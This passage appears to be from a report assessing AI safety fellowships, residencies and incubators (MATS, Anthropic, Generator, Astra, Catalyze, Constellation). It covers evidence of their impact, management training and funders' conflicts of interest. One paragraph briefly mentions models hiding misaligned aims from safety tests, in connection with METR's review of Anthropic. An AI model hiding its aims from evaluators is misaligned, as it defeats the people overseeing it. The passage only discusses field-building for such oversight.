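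In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that such motivated people are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, and that MATS may be taking credit for having picked good people, or "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". Kidd thinks that without MATS, most junior researchers would have to apply for a grant, move to a city with other researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails. His reply is reasonable, since being willing to work unpaid doesn't get anyone a mentor.

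The only published estimates of the difference MATS made come from its alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS combined the two answers, so the share who said "probably" is unknown. 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Of those who had got past a first job interview, only 8% thought MATS had not helped. These answers do not show how many alumni would have worked in AI safety anyway.

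MATS surveyed its alumni again in late 2025 and received 123 replies. The results are on the unsigned website, probably MATS's own, that also hosts the analyses of its selection process.

The employment table in the report on this survey can't be right, because it lists 94% of the respondents from one group as working at AI safety organisations and 100% of the same group as working at leading AI companies. The text beside the table gives a lower range for safety organisations, from 50% to 80% or more. According to the site, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so even correct figures would be an upper limit.

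In the report's own table, alumni credited MATS with better research or technical skill (32 mentions) about as often as with a stronger résumé (30), and more often than with professional connections (24) or a mentor's reference (21). The report's claim that alumni mostly credited MATS with connections and a stronger résumé, and mentioned skills less often, makes sense only if the last three counts are added together, which gives 75 mentions. In 2024, too, more alumni said MATS had improved their skills (49%) than said it had given them credentials employers would recognise (38%). There is no good reason to conclude that alumni valued MATS mainly for its name.

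Fellowships add to the supply of capable leaders when they improve fellows' skills. A credential only helps employers find capable people sooner, so if fellowships provided mostly credentials, doubling the number of places would do little for an organisation that can't find a research director.

### Comparing fellows with similar people

Records of alumni publications show how hard it is to separate training from selection. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications* gives the number of fellows who had published at least one paper. Fellows who stayed for the extension did better in every cohort:

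| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

The extra months surely helped some people finish a paper. But MATS selects fellows for the extension, so those who stayed were probably more likely to publish anyway. We can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to each.

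Thomas-Walters adds a second difficulty, that somebody else might have done the job just as well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 alumni work in AI safety and 50 of them would have done so anyway. If employers could have filled half of the other 30 posts with equally good people, the field has gained only 15 researchers. Kidd would object that this ignores speed, because MATS's main aim is to get people into the field faster. If the 50 each started six months sooner, the field also gained 25 years of work. The 15 additional researchers would need 20 months to do as much, so speed is a large part of the benefit for anyone who thinks the next two years are critical.

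Junior researchers are fairly easy to replace when good applicants are plentiful, but senior ones are much harder to replace. One alumnus who ends up running an oversight organisation could therefore contribute more than a dozen alumni in junior jobs combined, even though each counts equally in an employment rate.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got into a programme with those who just missed out. The two groups have nearly the same application scores, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. The programmes already have the scores, and researchers could look up most of the careers online. Past applicants might first have to consent, but programmes would not have to change how they choose fellows. This avoids Kidd's main objection to choosing fellows by lottery, that mentors would get weaker fellows when time is short.

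A single cohort would be too small to estimate the programme's effect precisely. Suppose 80% of 60 fellows just above the admission cutoff were working in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 60% of 60 applicants just below it. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points. If the second figure were 70%, researchers couldn't rule out that the programme had no effect. Several programmes would have to pool their data to get a more precise estimate, as Thomas-Walters recommends. Some rejected applicants would also have joined Astra or LASR Labs, so the comparison would measure the advantage of MATS over the next best option.

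Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, has investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but never published the results, and that MATS is working on a new analysis of its own. He also says that Sara Price, who took part in the spring 2024 extension and later joined Anthropic, got her job because of MATS. If so, a survey five months after the extension was too early to judge its effects.

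Researchers would learn very little about leaders from even a good comparison, because leaders are so rare. If 2% of fellows eventually led an oversight organisation or a team in one, compared with 1% of similar people who missed out, researchers would need more than 2,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, but MATS takes about 300 fellows a year. People near the cut-off may also be the wrong group to study if most future leaders are among the strongest applicants.

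Early judgements of a junior researcher's promise may be unreliable. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher's retrospective comparison of early and later ratings of the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. Of the two people who turned out best, one was first rated "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

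## Programmes for experienced professionals and founders

An oversight organisation that needs a research director next year can hire somebody who has already run a laboratory, a company or a government office and teach that person about AI safety, because this year's fellows won't have enough experience by then. The field can also help researchers found organisations and learn to lead by running them, as Hobbhahn did at Apollo. Several programmes for each approach started in 2026, and most are too new to have results.

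### What happens when experienced people apply

In 2026 a small group of people trying to move into AI safety ran two rounds of interviews about hiring. In the first round they approached about 20 organisations, spoke with senior staff seven times and received one written answer. Most of these organisations worked on governance or on helping the field grow. In the second round they interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and seven heads of organisations or recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, law, government and health care.

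Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had attempted. One applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. Seven could no longer justify continuing, and five had started their own projects instead.

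Employers had little time to assess each applicant. One received 670 applications for a single post, and estimates of the time employers spend on each CV ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. Thirty seconds is too short to judge how useful 15 years in a health ministry would be to an AI safety organisation. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready to go further, which is hard to reconcile with the Generator organisers' figure of none to five qualified applicants. But a good CV can mislead. Another employer found that people with impressive operations records did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background did very well.

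These interviews can't show how often experienced applicants fail. The interviewers had a personal interest in the answer. They found most of the professionals through responses to their first article, which described how hard the field is to enter, so people who got a job quickly had less reason to reply. They also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking.

The account of the eight-month process describes only one case, but it is worrying. The best senior candidates usually have other offers, so a slow process will tend to lose them first and keep the people with the fewest alternatives.

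Some of the resistance to outsiders may be prejudice. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The reader pointed out that public health officials often have to act on poor information. The view that government employees are too rigid is especially odd for oversight work, since the British institute is now one of the largest oversight organisations and its director came from an intelligence agency.

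### How much a leader needs to know about AI safety

Several employers in the first round thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks to do most jobs outside research. Professional judgement and contacts in government or industry take years to acquire, so on this view employers should hire people who already have them and teach them about AI safety. One interviewee described a senior professional who joined an organisation with no AI safety experience to handle its relations with other institutions, understood enough within weeks, and made the organisation much more effective.

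Employers disagreed more about research managers. One thought even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought seniority mattered more.

A reader who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn the field in weeks without a lot of individual teaching, which few organisations provide. People in AI safety disagree widely about how things could go wrong, and the reader warned that newcomers who reduce these views to a few bullet points wrongly think they understand them. An employer would also have to limit the promotion prospects of anyone hired without a grasp of strategy. An accountant might accept that limit, but there would be little point in hiring a future director under it.

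Kairos and Constellation, which run the Generator Residency, think experienced people usually do well in finance, law and human resources, which they call "hard ops", without knowing AI safety. In "soft ops", such as managing programmes or finding talented people, they think knowledge of the field matters more than professional expertise, because the job is largely to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss.

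Employers also disagree about commitment. Some put it first because they can teach somebody the field but can't make them care about it. Others think that anyone who accepts the pay and uncertainty of an AI safety job has already shown enough commitment. The interviewers suspected that employers often mistake a lack of knowledge for a lack of commitment, since a newcomer may not know the phrases people in the field use to express concern. No one has tested whether committed hires or experienced ones do better.

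How much an experienced professional needs to learn about AI safety before joining an oversight organisation depends on which decisions they will make. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's four reasons for thinking hidden misalignment very unlikely. An experienced epidemiologist or auditor would probably ask at once whether all four could fail together, but to answer, they would need to know how a model might hide its aims from each kind of test. That knowledge is specific enough to learn, though six months seems more realistic than a few weeks. A finance director can manage without it, but whoever decides whether the evidence is good enough to publish needs it, and in a small organisation that will often be the head.

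The most important commitment for an overseer is to publish findings even when they annoy a company that might later offer them a job. Years in the AI safety community don't prove that someone will do this, and may leave them with close friends at the company. Experienced people from outside the field could therefore ease both the shortage and the problem of social ties, provided they learn enough to disagree with the companies' experts.

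### The MATS Residency

The MATS Residency is the most ambitious new programme for experienced people. MATS took applications for the first intake from August to October 2026 and plans to make offers by the end of December, so the first residents will start in early 2027. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, the programme will take up to 30 people a year and pay them annual salaries of $155,000 to $285,000 for 6 to 24 months. MATS will also pay up to $25,000 towards moving costs, including those of a partner and children. Residents have to spend only a third of their time at its offices in Berkeley, London or Washington. A scientist with a family could accept these terms much more easily than the $6,400 a month that fellows receive.

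Residents choose one of three tracks, which MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes. Bridge is for people with deep expertise who need time to learn about AI safety, build a record in it or meet people who work on it. Newcomers begin with an orientation week and a "Translation Sprint", presumably to connect their old expertise with their new subject. A placement desk then tells them about opportunities and writes referral letters. The letters could help a lot in a field where employers trust people they know, because they would give a laboratory head from another science a reference from somebody in AI safety.

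Bridge's entry requirements are less clear. On its website, MATS invites experts in diplomacy, liability law, regulation and many other fields. But when MATS announced the Residency, it wrote that Bridge was not for people new to research, and every Bridge applicant has to submit a research plan. A former regulator who has never done research might make a good head of an oversight organisation, but would probably struggle to get a place.

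Anchor offers independent researchers one or two years as something like a staff scientist. They pursue their own agenda, with computing and operations staff to support them, and from the second block they check in with a peer every two weeks. After 12 months, those making strong progress get a fuller review to guide their second year. MATS recommends Anchor to people whose main difficulty is "scaling my ideas without becoming a manager". It is therefore probably excellent training in research taste but poor training in running a team. A former Anchor resident might do well as chief scientist under a good manager, but an oversight organisation that made one its head would have to find management skills elsewhere.

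Incubation is for people who want to start a new research agenda or an organisation to pursue it. They can apply alone or as a team, but at least one member must have some research ability relevant to safety. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* requires each application to include a plan for the first 90 days and to state what evidence would make the founders revise, pause or stop the project. Applicants also describe how they would deal with dangerous findings and what they would publish.

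Suppose a team wants to test AI companies' monitoring software from outside. It might promise to stop if no company has agreed to give it access after 90 days. The team would then have to find out first whether it could get access. Steinhardt's rule also favours starting there, because that step is probably the most likely to fail. A vaguer promise, such as stopping if the idea proved unpromising, would let the founders explain away almost any result.

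MATS reviews all residents, typically every 12 weeks. Its *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard* explains that a resident submits a summary of the work, the evidence it produced and the aims for the next block. A panel of MATS staff and outside advisers assesses the submission and recommends whether support should continue. Incubation residents also have a workshop on funding at the end of their first block. If their project fails, MATS will help them close it down properly.

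In two years a resident would have about eight reviews. An observer who saw five successes in eight projects would be about 90% confident that the researcher had good research taste, under the assumptions used earlier to show how little one result reveals. The panel will learn somewhat less than this from its reviews, because MATS wants residents to work on questions that take years, so the panel will often have to judge progress instead of results.

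MATS asks applicants what they would do if they didn't get a place. If it compared its residents with rejected applicants, as Thomas-Walters proposes for fellowships, it could also check what each group did against these answers. With 30 residents a year the sample would be small, but this would be better evidence than most programmes for experienced people are likely to have.

### The Anthropic Residency

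Anthropic has started a shorter programme for a similar group. It is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who have led ambitious work and intend to move into AI full-time. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and the pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applications closed on 22 November 2026.

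Each resident gets an Anthropic mentor, talks, time for private study and a computing budget. The company argues that research increasingly depends on being able to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields can often do this already. It points out that many senior AI researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers.

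That is encouraging, but most of those researchers may have switched when they were young. Somebody with 20 years in physics has probably learned to choose problems well, but their detailed sense of which approaches work in physics may be of little use in AI. Residents will also work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so they will get less practice at setting an agenda than one might expect from the argument for the programme. Six months should be enough to show whether a good physicist can judge AI experiments, whereas six weeks would allow little more than an introduction.

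Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research afterwards, at the company or elsewhere. How much the programme helps oversight organisations will depend largely on how many residents leave Anthropic, and the pay gives them a strong reason to stay.

### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation designed Generator for generalists, mainly ambitious junior people. They planned for 15 to 30 residents, and 27 came to Berkeley for three months from June 2026. The residents received $6,000 a month, housing and project funding. They spent the first few weeks meeting people and refining their proposals, then carried out a project alone or in a group, with mentors from organisations including METR. Some residents could continue for another three months.

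*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the residents' projects. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event in September for experienced professionals considering AI safety. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis set up the Longitude DC Intensive, an eight-day course to help 15 technical people move into government policy. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a directory in which organisations can share information about applicants who agree to it. MATS, Constellation and Kairos were preparing to test the directory. If it works, employers will more easily find good candidates whom another organisation narrowly rejected.

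Fernando Smith worked on M3, which the summer post describes as an AI security matching platform with no mentors. By November, M3 was a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026).

Other residents joined existing teams. Andrew Wei worked on recruitment and strategy at METR. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organisation, and spent much of his time on recruitment. A chief of staff sees how a leader makes decisions and which problems fill the leader's day, which is hard to learn from a course.

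More than half of the residents named in the post worked mainly on recruiting, training or placing other people. This focus makes sense if those activities are the bottleneck, but a programme whose participants mostly start more programmes could look productive for years without filling any senior posts. The organisers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have a full-time one within 12 months, so the programme's results can first be properly judged in August 2027.

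### Founding tracks at MATS and Astra

MATS added a founding and field-building track to its ordinary fellowship in autumn 2026, and the track's first cohort finished on 4 December. MATS started the track because, according to its *Founding and Field-Building*, the field has more promising ideas than general managers to carry them out. The track accepts would-be founders, generalists and managers, and does not require research experience. Applicants to one stream, which supports an alignment research team, are expected to have either a strong record outside AI safety, such as five years at a top consultancy with unusually fast promotion, or experience running a fellowship or something similar within the field.

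What fellows learn depends on the mentor. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* describes a stream in which founders imagine how AI might cause harm, choose one threat, and look for a way to reduce it that suits their skills. By the end, they should have a first strategy they can use to recruit a team and raise money. Erwan offers at least two half-hour meetings a week. Staff of Halcyon Futures, which invests in AI safety start-ups, meet their fellows every other week. They give founders complete freedom but expect them to build something. Their generalist fellows may instead go through thousands of contacts to find people for the companies Halcyon supports. At Eleos, a nonprofit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, fellows might organise events.

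A founder who leaves Erwan's stream with a strategy has not yet hired anybody. They would mostly learn to manage people during the extension phase or after it.

Astra, Constellation's five-month fellowship, is older. In its first cohort, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, and later co-founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Michael Chen worked with METR during the same fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt, another Astra fellow, now runs a team at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, and says his Astra mentor taught him a lot about doing good research.

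Constellation reports that over 80% of that first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, but it doesn't give the number of people or explain how it counted them. The programme has also changed considerably. Constellation chose its first fellows in late 2023 and expected them to do ten weeks of research on a $15,000 grant, whereas today's fellowship is about twice as long and better paid. The first cohort's figure is therefore not evidence of how well the current fellowship works, though it may well do better.

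The strategy and governance stream that began in September 2026 is the part of Astra best suited to future leaders. Constellation created it because organisations had complained that even graduates of established programmes often lacked strategic judgement and initiative. The stream is meant for three groups: people with several years in AI safety, who can work on a neglected problem without a mentor; promising juniors; and mid-career professionals from fields such as law and national security. The last group must already have had meaningful contact with AI safety, for instance through a fellowship such as ERA or Pivotal, so a senior official new to the field could not join directly.

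### Incubators

An incubator gives people advice, contacts and often money to help them found organisations. Catalyze Impact, which held its pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25, put the most effort into creating teams. *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* asks for researchers who have completed MATS or something comparable, operations people who know at least as much about AI safety as a BlueDot course teaches, and all-rounders. The programme helps them find co-founders with the skills they lack. This follows Kidd's suggestion of pairing a good researcher with a good operator, and gives the pair some time to find out whether they can work together.

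Eleven organisations took part in the pilot, working on subjects ranging from hardware security to law reform. Catalyze Impact reported that several had already received some funding from donors and investors in its network. Many were seeking another $50,000 to $1.5 million each.

Unusually, Catalyze set its targets in advance. *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* included a target for at least 30% of the organisations, meaning four of the eleven, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. That year ended in early 2026, so anyone with access to the accounts could now check the result. Raising money only shows that funders were persuaded, but meeting another target, at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years, would give some evidence of the quality of the research.

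Seldon Lab in San Francisco is more like a commercial start-up accelerator. It planned a second batch of five to ten teams from January to April 2026, all working on AI security, assurance or related infrastructure. It aimed to help them find customers and investors, and it raised money for the programme by selling a stake in itself. Founders in the programme would learn to build a business that can pay its own staff, which most AI safety charities can't do. Seldon Lab listed press coverage in outlets such as *TIME* among its achievements, but that coverage doesn't show whether the companies make AI safer.

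Halcyon Futures is a nonprofit and an investment fund. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, it works with founders and leaders from business, policy and universities, and holds private retreats where they can meet researchers and funders. It doesn't seem to teach a fixed course. It has a portfolio of companies, but an investment doesn't show that a company makes AI safer.

Constellation has replaced its four-month incubator, which accepted people who had not yet decided what to build, with a Founders Residency for people who have. It will host three to six teams in Berkeley from 11 January to 2 July 2027, and will provide desks, introductions to funders, help with hiring and regular meetings with a member of staff. The residency has no curriculum, and Constellation neither pays the founders nor takes a share of their organisations. It expects most teams to have money already.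 Constellation would like to see projects such as independent assessments of AI developers and new ways to test models and verify companies' commitments, so the residency is the incubator most directly aimed at oversight.

BlueDot's *Incubator Week* lets people who are unsure about founding an organisation try it for five days. It brings pairs of friends or colleagues to San Francisco, pays all their expenses and offers up to $200,000 in grants. About 50 people have taken part. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, is seeking ambitious founders through *Project Tailwind*. It compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, where independent bodies certify products, investigate accidents or audit accounts. With so many programmes on offer, capable founders now have little trouble finding advice, but they may find it harder to hire experienced people, since every new organisation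 needs them too.

### Practice in managing people

Most of these programmes help more with research or strategy than with managing staff. None of them has published a measure of how well its participants manage afterwards, so the judgements in the table below are based on what participants do during each programme.

| Programme | Practice in managing people | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
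| MATS Residency: Bridge | Little | None, starts in early 2027 |
| MATS Residency: Anchor | Almost none, by design | None, starts in early 2027 |
| MATS Residency: Incubation | Some, if the founder hires staff | None, starts in early 2027 |
| Anthropic Residency | Little or none | None |
| Generator Residency | Some, through running projects and events | New programmes and tools; no job figures |
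| MATS founding track | Little before the extension phase | None, first cohort has just finished |
| Astra | Little | Over 80% of an earlier, shorter cohort in AI safety jobs; AI Futures Project |
| Catalyze Impact | Some, mostly in working with a co-founder | Eleven organisations in the pilot, some with funding |
| Seldon Lab | Some, if the team hires staff | Start-ups, but no figures on their effect on safety |
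| Halcyon Futures | Depends on the organisation | A portfolio of companies, but no figures on their effect on safety |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Probably the most, for teams that are hiring | None, starts in January 2027 |

Founders get the most realistic practice because they have to choose their first employees and then work with them, but the mistakes they make while learning harm those employees. Up to four people from each organisation can work at Constellation, so a founder will manage at most three people there. That is enough to learn how to review work and give bad news, but the head of METR has to do much more.

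Experienced professionals may need less management practice. A professor who has supervised 20 doctoral students has probably had to deal with a failing project and a quarrel over credit. Bridge is useful to that professor because it teaches AI safety, and its lack of management training hardly matters. But a brilliant researcher who works alone would finish Bridge unprepared to lead.

The most direct attempt to teach management came from Joe Hajj, a Generator resident. He interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their difficulties, wrote a course based on their answers, and began testing it as a series of workshops with his adviser, Max Dalton. New managers in the field seldom get training and mostly learn by trial and error. A course like this costs little, and it reaches people who already have staff and can apply the lessons right away. An oversight organisation about to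 promote its first research lead could reasonably try it before looking for a residency.

### Money and advice from AI companies

Some future overseers will have received training or money from the companies they examine. Someone who completes the Anthropic Residency will know from the inside how a leading company works, knowledge that METR had to negotiate to get. They will also have earned up to $250,000 from Anthropic and may still hope for a job there. Anthropic's rule against its outside evaluators owning its shares wouldn't cover past pay or hopes of a job. A former resident could examine other companies immediately, but should probably wait before examining Anthropic, and should disclose the placement in any case.

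The MATS Residency's advisers include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which could create conflicts of interest. MATS describes advisers as a resource for residents, not as supervisors, but they take part in the reviews that influence whether a resident's support continues. If a resident found a serious weakness in OpenAI's safety tests and an OpenAI employee was on the review panel, the resident would have reason to worry, even if the employee was fair. MATS could remove most of the problem by asking advisers not to review work that concerns their employer.

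The Constellation team that supports Astra also supports the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, and some of Astra's mentors take part through those company programmes. Constellation's building houses more than 25 organisations and often hosts people from AI companies, so founders of a new oversight body could easily meet the people they need to question. They would also form the kind of friendships that critics already criticise METR for. The founders could keep this access and limit the damage by publishing their ties to the companies from the start.

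Investors can also put pressure on a start-up that sells safety tests to AI companies, because they may be unhappy if it offends its largest customer. Apollo has faced a version of this problem since it became a for-profit company. Constellation takes no equity, so it at least has no financial stake in its founders' sales.

Pooled money is safer for an overseer than money from a single company, because a company that dislikes a finding can't easily withdraw its share of a common fund from one evaluator. One such fund is the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 and which has more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio among the recipients, for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. SecureBio is also one of Anthropic's outside evaluators,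 and Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The grant was one of several chosen from over 100 proposals, and it is no evidence that SecureBio would be lenient towards Anthropic. But a company can still decide whether to contribute to the next round, so an overseer who depended entirely on such a fund would be only partly protected.
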